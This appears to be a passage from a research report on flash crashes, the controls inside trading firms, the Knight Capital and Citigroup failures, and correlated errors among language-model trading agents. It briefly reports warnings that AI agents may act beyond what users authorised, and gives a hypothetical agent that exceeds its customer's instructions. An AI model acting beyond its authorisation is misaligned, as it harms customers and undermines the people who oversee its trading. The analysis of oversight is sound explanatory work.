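All three of the series that can show a trend rise. Christensen and co-authors estimate that the number of drift bursts in the six pooled contracts grew by 5 to 10% a year. Sub-second events roughly doubled between 2014 and 2021, and LULD pauses increased in both 2024 and 2025. These increases came after US regulators tightened the rules in response to the 2010 crash, so the new rules did not end fast price moves.

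Price bands are mainly meant to keep trades from happening far from the recent price, which makes a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010 unlikely during normal hours. Each time a band limits the depth of a crash, it may add a pause to the count, so more pauses could mean that more crashes stopped early. The pause counts also don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison. LULD replaced an earlier, cruder system of pauses for single stocks and was meant to pause trading less often, so counts from the two systems measure different things. Official yearly reports on LULD began only in March 2020, according to the LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page.

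The growth of algorithmic trading may explain the earlier increases, but it is a less convincing explanation for the latest one. Henrichs and colleagues cite a figure that algorithms already accounted for 92% of US share trading by 2019, which left little room for further growth. The number of exchange-traded products, which are funds and similar securities that trade like shares, rose by 14% in 2025, so there were more securities in which trading could be paused. Volatility also increased in most categories of security.

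None of these counts isolates AI trading. Brogaard, Desagre, Bellia and their co-authors sort traders by speed or by their duties to the exchange, so their categories do not show whether a program was trained. The studies also do not record whether a person approved an order, watched the program that sent it, or set its limits. To measure the effect of oversight, researchers would need order records with this information, preferably from similar firms that supervise their programs differently.

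### Too few large crashes to test

Crashes that hit a whole market are what regulators worry about most, and there are very few of them. Suppose they come once every two years on average, roughly the pace of the episodes in US shares, Treasuries and sterling between 2010 and 2016. A decade then brings 5 on average, but the number varies by chance. If crashes arrive independently of one another, they follow a Poisson process, and the probability of exactly k crashes in a decade is

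P(k) = e^(−5) × 5^k / k!

To show that the rate has gone up, a researcher needs to count enough crashes in a decade that the total would be unlikely at the old rate. By convention, "unlikely" means a probability of no more than 5%. If the rate had not changed, nine or more crashes would happen in 6.8% of decades and ten or more in 3.2%, so the researcher needs at least ten.

| True rate | Average per decade | Chance of 10 or more |
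|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 3% |
| Up by half | 7.5 | 22% |
| Doubled | 10 | 54% |
| Tripled | 15 | 93% |

Even if AI trading doubled the rate of large crashes, the chance of detecting the increase with ten years of data would be only about 54%. With twenty years of data, the threshold would be 16 crashes and the chance would rise to 84%. By then, the AI traders in the market would probably be very different from those at the start.

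The real problem is harder than this calculation suggests. The old rate is a guess from a handful of events. Crashes may also cluster, as the sub-second events do, which would make unusually high counts more likely by chance. If the rate did go up, AI would be only one of many things that had changed.

Small crashes are common enough to show a trend within a few years, but they can stand in for large ones only if both have the same causes. Studies by Brogaard et al. and Bellia et al. give some reason to doubt this, since they found that fast traders and market makers helped when one share was in trouble but made things worse when several were. More of these traders could mean fewer small crashes and deeper large ones. A fall in the number of small crashes would then be falsely reassuring, and a rise would not prove that a large crash had become more likely.

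### South Korea, June 2026

Some of the most dramatic falls of 2026 were not flash crashes. On 23 June, the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, fell 9.99%, one day after closing at a record high. It opened almost unchanged and then slid for most of the session (Jun, 2026, *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*). The exchange suspended sell orders from trading programs for five minutes in the morning and halted all trading for 20 minutes in the afternoon, but neither measure produced a recovery that day.

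Foreign investors sold shares worth a net 5.79 trillion won ($3.8 billion), while small investors bought a record 11.11 trillion won. An analyst at Kiwoom Securities put the fall down mainly to investors taking profits on chip makers, since oil prices, bond yields and the dollar had barely moved. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) also mentions worries about the cost of AI infrastructure. AI was involved as an investment, but neither account attributes the selling to AI traders.

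The index recovered some ground, but over days. It gained 5.42% on 25 June, according to Prokerala's *Seoul bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and the next day it dropped more than 8% before the exchange halted trading again. This was the fifth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). An earlier fall of 8.29%, on 8 June, followed concerns about chip makers' profits and interest rates, according to Jun's *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (2026). By 21 July the index was 26% below its high. Investors seem to have changed their minds about what chip makers were worth, and automated selling may have sped this up without causing it.

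### China's dispute over quantitative funds

Chinese technology shares fell steeply the following month. In the week of 13 to 17 July, the Shanghai Composite index lost 5.81% and a broad index of Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market lost 17.46%, according to Wallstreetcn's *量化私募业绩遭遇集体回撤，“量化砸盘”争议再起*. Many investors blamed quantitative funds, which choose trades using statistical models, some trained by machine learning.

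The critics' best argument rests on market estimates in Huxiu's *跌停潮之后* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the episode, that quantitative funds hold only 2 to 3% of the value of tradable mainland shares but account for 30 to 40% of daily trading. If many of them use similar models and similar loss limits, they could all sell at once. Another Chinese article, Huxiu's *量化“罪与罚”* (2026), describes the critics' fear of a feedback loop driven by stop-loss sales.

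A committee of China's fund industry association told 杜 (*科技股大跌是因为“量化砸盘”？*, 2026) that many quantitative firms had been net buyers on days of steep falls, some on a large scale. Wu (*Quant funds blamed for China's market decline. Data suggests they softened fall*, 2026) presents this as industry data. But the committee said it had learned this by asking leading brokers and the funds themselves, which had an obvious interest in the answer. A fund can also be a net buyer over a whole day and still sell during the worst ten minutes. Settling this would require minute-by-minute figures for each type of trader.

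The July decline as a whole was not a flash crash, because it lasted weeks and there was news to explain it. On 2 July, the US technology company Meta announced that it would rent out spare computing power, which suggested to investors that the AI infrastructure boom might be near its peak. Shares in the same industry also fell in South Korea and the United States. Prices rebounded sharply at times, including on 9 July, when the STAR 50 index of leading technology shares gained 8.41%, but more falls followed.

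Huxiu's analysis concludes that quantitative funds did not start the decline but may have compressed several weeks of selling into a few days. This is plausible, and it would matter for investors who had to sell in those days, but the analysis infers it from how the funds work without measuring what they did.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 is a mixed case. Prices plunged after President Trump announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed to buy, and trading platforms automatically close such positions when the price falls too far. These liquidations came to $19 billion, a figure that also appears in *The February Wick*, a blog post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz. The figure is the value of the positions closed, not the fall in the coins' total value.

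The fall began as a response to real news, and bitcoin regained only some of its loss in the following hours. Several smaller coins fell much further and quickly recovered a large part of the loss, which looks more like a flash crash. The event is probably best described as a justified fall that included flash crashes. The forced sales happened automatically, without human approval, but they followed fixed rules and did not need AI.

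### Two unconfirmed stories from 2026

Two quotable accounts describe crashes caused by AI agents in early 2026. Both have so far been found only on company blogs, and both contain claims that cannot be true.

The first is CallSphere's *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident*, published by a company that sells AI voice agents. According to this account, on 11 March 2026 at least 23 AI agents at six firms reacted to the same analyst's note, and the S&P 500 then fell 2.3% in 47 seconds before recovering almost completely within four minutes. The supposed loss was $500 million in market value.

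The companies in the S&P 500 were worth more than $50 trillion at the time, so a 2.3% fall would have erased over $1 trillion, more than 2,000 times the $500 million in the story. CallSphere attributes the $500 million to a group of medium-sized technology companies, but a loss that small could not have moved the index by 2.3%.

The prices of individual shares are a problem too. Three chip makers supposedly ended the 47 seconds 18 to 24% below their opening prices. Unless much of that fall had come earlier in the morning, LULD's price bands would have blocked the lowest trades, and a five-minute pause would have lasted longer than the whole recovery. The dates are also odd, because CallSphere says the SEC released a preliminary report on Saturday 14 March and its chair announced new rules on Sunday 15 March.

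In the second story, BlockEden.xyz describes a "February Wick" in which 15,000 AI agents using the same open-source model crashed a market on the Solana blockchain in three seconds and destroyed $400 million. The post lists a block, or numbered batch of transactions, for each second, from 1,234,567 to 1,234,570. But it also gives Solana's block time as 400 milliseconds, so three seconds should have taken seven or eight blocks instead of three. At that speed, Solana would also have reached block 1,234,567 within six days of its launch in 2020.

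BlockEden.xyz does not give the day of the crash or name the trading model or the asset. If the crash happened, a few transaction records would be enough to check it, because Solana's transactions are public. A record from an exchange or the SEC would be enough to check the March story. Until such records appear, neither story should count as a flash crash or as evidence that AI agents cause them.

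## What people and preset limits do inside trading firms

The law sets out many of the controls inside trading firms, and regulators have published minute-by-minute accounts of what happened when those controls failed. These sources make the controls easier to study than they would be from counts of crashes, which don't measure how well firms supervised the programs involved. In 2012, a program at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and in 2022 a trader at Citigroup typed a number into the wrong box. The regulators didn't blame AI in either account, but an AI trader's orders pass through the same kinds of controls.

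### From signal to kill switch

Suppose a trained model forecasts that a stock's price will fall, and the firm's software turns the forecast into an order to sell 50,000 shares. An execution algorithm splits this "parent" order into 100 "child" orders of 500 shares each and sends them to an exchange over several minutes.

The firm's first chance to stop the sale is when it decides whether to use the program. A manager can take weeks to make this decision. Once the program is running, a trader could still approve each parent order, or even each child order if the program is slow enough.

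In the next step, the pre-trade check, software compares every order with the firm's preset limits and rejects it if it is too large or priced too far from the market, or if too many orders have arrived in a short time. Some limits are hard blocks, which take effect in a tiny fraction of a second and which the trader cannot override. Others are soft blocks, which are warnings that the trader can dismiss, so they work only if the trader takes them seriously.

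An order that passes the firm's checks goes to the exchange, which may have its own size limits. Unless those limits block it, the exchange fills the order as soon as there is a match. Once a trade is complete, the firm can only reverse it with another trade or ask the exchange to cancel it as an obvious error.

From then on the firm relies on live monitoring. Software alerts a person when orders or positions look wrong, and that person has to work out the cause and decide whether to use the kill switch.

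| Stage | Who or what can stop the order | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the program | A manager | Days or weeks |
| Approval of the order, if the firm requires it | A trader | Several seconds |
| Pre-trade check | Hard blocks | Millionths of a second |
| Arrival at the exchange | The exchange's own limits | Under a thousandth of a second |
| Live monitoring | A trader or risk manager, after an alert | Seconds to many minutes |
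| Kill switch | Anyone with access to it | Under a second after someone presses it |

These figures are estimates, but the differences between them are too large for precision to matter much. The faulty program described earlier sells 10,000 shares a second. European rules give monitoring software up to five seconds to raise an alert, by which time the program could have sold 50,000 shares. If the supervisor takes another ten seconds to react, the total rises to 150,000. A cap of 20,000 shares would stop the program after two seconds, before the alert is due.

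A supervisor has time to step in between a slow language-model agent's orders, but that helps little if the agent sells its whole position in a single order.

The kill switch also leaves work for people, because it cancels waiting orders but does not undo trades. A firm that has bought in one market and not yet sold in another is left with a risk it did not intend to take. For a language-model agent, the switch must act directly on the orders, since an instruction to the model would not take effect until the model had read it and replied. None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined describes a way to halt trading without that wait.

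### What the law requires

The main American rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange and brokers that let customers do so through them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker's financial limits must be under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer or a software supplier cannot raise them.

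The European Union's rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more detailed. Traders and regulators call it RTS 6, and British regulators still hold firms to it.

| | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order goes out | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have a wrong-looking price or size, or seem to be duplicates | Block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume; cap the number of messages; limit repeated runs of a strategy |
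| During trading | Send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency stop | No explicit requirement | Be able to cancel any or all waiting orders immediately |
| Every year | Review the controls; the chief executive certifies them | Assess all trading systems and controls; senior management approves the report |

Neither rule requires a person to approve each order. RTS 6 does require a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new algorithm that places orders, and each substantial update to one. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm while it trades.

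RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Software is fast enough to make the urgent decision to stop, and the decision to restart can usually wait for a person.

A firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorise it.

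The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, considers trading algorithmic if a program chose the price, size or timing of an order, even if a person approved it (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out, and might argue that this makes their trading non-algorithmic because the legal definition refers to "limited or no human intervention". ESMA rejects that argument, so firms can use human approval in addition to preset limits but not instead of them.

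Compliance seems reasonably good, at least on paper. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British regulator, covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. The weaknesses were mostly in people's knowledge and responsibilities. At some firms, nobody had written down who was in charge of the controls, or compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the suppliers had developed them.

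### Guidance on AI

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but both apply to a trained model just as they do to hand-written trading rules. Regulators have mostly explained how to apply existing regulations instead of writing new ones. The briefing that ESMA (2026) announced on 26 February is not binding.

In its briefing, ESMA tells firms to consider every signal a model might produce when they set their limits. It notes that signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI often lead to orders with no human intervention. It also says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. This is a problem for programs that learn while they trade, because they may have changed many times since their last yearly assessment.

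ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This will be difficult with a large neural network, whose developers may not know why it chose a particular order.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to ESMA, these do not currently include AI-based algorithmic trading, although the list is reviewed yearly. For now, the legal duty to have people watch AI trading in the EU comes from RTS 6. The AI Act's transparency rules may still apply to systems that interact directly with people.

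The Federation of European Securities Exchanges, a trade association, argued for keeping a human in the loop for financial risks such as those from trading strategies, so that people still make the final decision (FESE, 2025). RTS 6 already requires something close to human approval of a strategy before its first use, but if FESE means that people should approve every order, much of today's trading would have to stop.

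The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, discussed generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). AI agents are a new topic in that report, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user authorised. For generative AI in general, its suggestions include logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people check regularly for errors.

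FINRA writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced trader may sense that a price looks wrong without being able to state a rule for it. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are already exploring agents that devise strategies and execute orders with varying amounts of human oversight.

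Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models. The survey covers AI models in general and combines two controls in one figure, so it doesn't show that trading desks lack kill switches.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

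On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The code reused an on-off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

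In late July a technician installed the new code but missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. On the missed server, the setting still activated Power Peg, which would keep buying or selling shares even after a customer's order was complete.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading began.

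In the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen raised no alerts, so staff had to notice problems themselves. It also did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

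Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. It ultimately lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

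The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a hard block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately. The account also held positions from other sources, so a workable limit might have been higher, but the unwanted positions would have reached even $100 million in less than a minute. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a loss limit.

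Knight's orders also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading. Because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, it did not push the whole market in one direction. If the fault had produced only sell orders, it would have been more likely to start a feedback loop.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year. Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm met the requirements. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

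### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's case began with human error. Two British regulators fined its London trading arm a total of £61.6 million and published separate accounts, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms.

On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the amount in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the instruction was to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

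The trader checked the order's value, but a data feed had failed and the system was using a default price of −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the expected number. Other fields showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them. The rest were soft, and the trader dismissed them all at once without reading the whole list. One soft block was meant to catch oversized baskets, but it could not show this basket's value because the feed had failed. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion for confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK".

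| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Amount entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

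The execution algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, but it sold $1.4 billion in under 14 minutes, about 24 times what the trader had intended. A broad index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sale and lasted a few minutes. ESMA's briefing refers to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where some of the selling took place.

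The desk that normally monitored such orders had staff on leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it had handed its duties to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. When its staff saw the market fall, they phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. An independent risk team was also watching, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

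The error cost Citigroup $48 million. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket, which the bank's New York desk had used since 2013, would have prevented it. London's hard limit applied to each stock separately and was set at $2 billion, more than 30 times the value of the entire basket the trader intended. The PRA had repeatedly given the firm feedback about its trading controls since 2018. Within two weeks, Citigroup had introduced a $4 billion limit per basket in London and cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

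### Why people reacted so late

The Citigroup trader was a human in the loop, who entered the order, received the warnings and confirmed the total. Knight's staff were humans on the loop, who saw the position grow while the program traded. Both firms had people in place, so more staff would not necessarily have helped.

At Citigroup, the 284 alerts about large orders appeared within about six seconds, close to the legal standard, but nobody who received them stopped the order. Late alerts were therefore not the main problem. A rule on alert speed shortens a step that was already quick, but not the slower one, in which a person has to notice the alert, believe it and connect it with the right order.

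The design of the alerts made this harder. At Knight, the early warnings looked like routine e-mail. At Citigroup, the important warnings were mixed in with hundreds of others, and the trader could dismiss them all with one click. People who often see harmless warnings probably get used to dismissing them. ESMA now recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order details, which might well have exposed the Citigroup trader's mistake. It also expects software to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, which Knight's router did not do.

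Hard blocks performed much better where they existed. Together with the other automatic controls, they stopped or suspended about 94% of the value of Citigroup's order. The remaining 6% was hundreds of times the intended sale, because Citigroup had set its limits too high and lacked the most important one.

These two cases cannot show how often people or hard blocks succeed, because regulators publish accounts of failures and seldom hear about errors that a supervisor caught in time. Still, the Citigroup case allows a fair comparison of people and software in one respect, because both handled the same order at the same time.

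A trained model could also fail in a way that is harder for people or preset limits to catch. Knight's router and Citigroup's basket produced absurd quantities, which a simple cap can detect. An AI trader might instead send a long series of bad orders that look ordinary. Limits on position and loss would still contain the damage to the firm, but only after some had occurred.

### Situations that no rule foresaw

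The best argument for human judgement also comes from Citigroup. Orders worth $24.6 billion had passed every automatic control and could have gone on trading all day, but the trader who had made the mistake stopped them.

At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, expecting a position that would gain if shares rose. The screen showed a large, fast-growing position that would gain if they fell. The trader realised something was wrong, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The trader knew what the trade was for, so did not need a rule defining the position as too large. Software could have made the same comparison only if someone had entered the trade's purpose beforehand.

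This worked partly because the algorithm was selling slowly. If it had sent all the orders to the market at once, a check ten minutes later would have been useless. Firms that want people to catch unforeseen errors need programs that trade slowly enough for people to intervene, or hard limits that contain the damage until someone does.

Firms also tend to write rules to prevent the last accident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market had opened. Knight introduced controls against that particular mistake but did not consider whether its systems could send other erroneous orders. None of the changes helped when its systems did so in August 2012.

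People also need to set the limits, since a limit that suits a calm market may block sensible trades in a volatile one. One Citigroup control suspended an order once the share price had moved 5% from its starting point. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, staff raised that threshold to 15%. This was probably reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

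Staff can also bypass a limit that is working. In May 2018, Citigroup was arranging for a client to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it into smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares, with no limit on the price. The share price jumped and fell back the next morning, which cost the firm $2.7 million. If staff had known about the matching sale, splitting both orders might have been harmless.

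Deciding when to use a kill switch takes judgement too, because shutting down an algorithm can remove buyers from a falling market. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder. A supervisor may need to cancel only the sell orders, or to reduce a position gradually. But the risk of disorder is a poor reason to hesitate when a program is plainly malfunctioning. Knight's engineers tried to repair the router while it was losing the firm millions of dollars a minute, and the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Staff are more likely to act in time if the firm has told them they may stop a program before investigating.

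### Customers who connect their own agents

Knight and Citigroup ran their own software. But when a retail broker lets customers connect AI agents, the customer chooses the agent, another company may supply the model, and the broker sends the orders to the market.

Under Rule 15c3-5, a US broker that gives customers access to an exchange must set and control financial limits for each customer, and cannot leave this to the customer or the AI company. But the rule exists to limit the broker's exposure and keep erroneous orders out of the market, not to protect customers from bad investments. Suppose a customer deposits $2,000 and asks an AI agent to buy shares in stable companies. The agent misreads a report and puts everything into one tiny company, whose share price then halves. The order was small, reasonably priced and fully paid for, so it would probably have passed every check the rule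 requires.

Limits on what the agent may buy, or how much it may lose, therefore depend on what the broker offers and what the customer chooses. Copying a published design may not help much. Wang and Saxena found that none of the seven designs with released code has a mechanism outside the language model that enforces a position limit or sells automatically at a set loss. All seven also lack the part that places orders, so whoever connects the agent to a broker has to supply it and could add limits there.

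It is also less clear who is monitoring a customer's agent. The customer may have connected it to avoid following the market all day, and the broker sees its orders but not necessarily the instructions or news articles behind them. A firm can keep the logs that FINRA suggests for an agent it runs itself, but when the agent is a customer's, the customer or the AI company may hold that information. The broker would need access to it to find out why the agent traded.

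European rules place more responsibility on the broker when a client has direct electronic access, which lets the client send orders to an exchange under the broker's trading code. The broker must run pre-trade checks and real-time monitoring separate from the client's. If the client is not a regulated investment firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for compliance.

A retail app may not count as direct access, since the broker usually decides how to route the orders. However, ESMA says that a firm executing orders from another market participant's algorithm is itself engaged in algorithmic trading and must comply with RTS 6. A European broker could therefore be responsible for a customer's agent even without direct access, though this is an inference, since the briefing does not discuss retail customers' AI agents.

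Rule 15c3-5 makes a broker answerable to a regulator, but it does not require the broker to refund a customer's losses because an agent traded badly. The customer, having authorised the agent, would normally bear those losses unless the contract or another law provides otherwise. A dispute is more likely if the agent exceeded its instructions, for example by selling shares the customer had told it to keep. The customer might blame the AI company, which might blame the wording of the instructions. If the broker let the agent trade with money outside its permitted account, the customer would have a stronger claim against the broker.

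A broker may also be the only party that can see many customers' agents selling the same share at once. Rule 15c3-5 mentions limits for individual securities "where appropriate", so a broker could cap its customers' combined orders in one share. But a cap on sales while the price is falling would keep some customers in a losing investment to protect the wider market, and they could reasonably object. According to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June 2026 about AI trading agents at registered brokers, including whether the agents' decisions might be correlated.

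## AI traders that react alike

Thousands of AI agents could sell the same share in the same minute for two reasons. They may copy one another, for example by selling because the price is falling. Or they may react alike, reaching the same decision separately, perhaps because they use the same language model to read the same article. "Herding" can mean either, although many economists use it only for copying. Laboratory experiments have mostly tested for copying, but officials have mostly warned about traders that react alike.

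### Sources of similarity

A language-model agent gets much of its behaviour from its base model, which usually comes from one of a few companies. If the base model tends to misread a certain kind of announcement, every agent built on it may make the same mistake. Agents can also trade alike because they use the same news feeds and price histories, or because their owners copied a popular prompt. When a vendor sells one trading agent to thousands of customers, a single update can change how every copy trades.

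Shared risk rules can make very different traders act alike. Suppose one fund bought a share because a neural network forecast a rise, and another bought it because its manager liked the company. If they paid similar prices and both must sell after a 5% loss, they will sell at about the same time.

Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) monitoring of the financial sector, warns in *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed* that supervisors may make financial firms more dependent on the same AI providers if their rules implicitly favour a small set of approved ones.

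### The effective number of independent traders

If many forecasters make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out when someone averages the forecasts. If the errors are correlated, less of them cancels. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally accurate. For N forecasters it is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, all N count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. Ten forecasters with a ρ of 0.68 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a thousand of these forecasters would be worth less than 1.5.

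The figure of 1.4 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a typical run, ten copies of a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, bet play money on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies bet in three rounds per question, and each saw the current market price before betting. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. The gap is within the margin of error, but the other nine copies clearly didn't help, and neither did raising the number of agents to 40.

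Begin and colleagues also tried to make the agents less alike:

| Ten agents | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, with little randomness in its answers | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Copies of one model, average of four model families | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Llama, with a different role for each copy, such as sceptic | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Part of the similarity comes from preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers like those that people or other models rated higher. In a model with 70 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a developer would have good reason to keep it. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may make the errors look more alike than they would be in trading.

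Larger models from different companies may be more similar than the table suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts from each of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations among people are typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

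In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) provides the closest evidence to real trading. From February to November 2026, Zhang collected daily buy or sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US shares, mostly in technology. When all three models made a call on the same share, they unanimously recommended buying at least 95% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers.

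That result overstates how similar the models are, because Zhang doesn't count a recommendation to hold as a call. Over the whole period, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were to sell, compared with 1.8% of Claude's. Most of DeepSeek's sell calls must have come when at least one of the other models made no call, so they are missing from the comparison. Still, Zhang cites Kim and co-authors' analysis of more than 300 language models, in which the larger and more accurate models had the most strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

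### From similar decisions to falling prices

These studies measure whether models make the same mistakes. Trading decisions affect the order book whether they are right or wrong, so the correlation between decisions also matters for crashes. If 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of selling in any minute, an average of 50 will sell however similar they are, but their similarity affects how much that number varies.

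| Correlation of decisions | Effective number of agents | Average number of sellers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 98 |
| 0.68 | 1.5 | 50 | 180 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 218 |

If 1,000 agents each sell in 5% of minutes and act independently, more than 75 will very rarely sell in the same minute. If their decisions are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 sell together in 5% of minutes and nobody sells in the rest, so a market full of similar agents could look unusually calm most of the time.

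Similarity has a comparable effect on feedback strength. If g is always 0.5, a first fall of 2% grows to 4%. Suppose instead that the agents are so similar that half the time almost none react, which makes g 0.1, and half the time almost all react, which makes it 0.9. The average g is still 0.5, but the total fall is now either 2.2% or 20%, with an average of 11%. Similar agents can therefore make crashes deeper even if they are no more inclined to sell than anyone else.

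### A model in which risk grows faster than adoption

In April 2026, Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, published a model in which the danger rises faster than the share of investors using AI. Its central quantity is

r = φρβ / λ′

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of institutions that trade on AI signals | 0.70 |
| ρ | Weight of the error that all AI signals share | 0.60 |
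| β | Share of any gap between price and value that carries over into the value itself | 0.28 |
| λ′ | Price impact, adjusted for the feedback from price to value | 0.34 to 0.78, implied by the other estimates |

The ρ here is the weight on the error that AI traders share, whereas in the effective-number formula it is the correlation between two traders' errors. If the shared and separate errors have the same variance, a weight of 0.60 produces a correlation of only 0.36.

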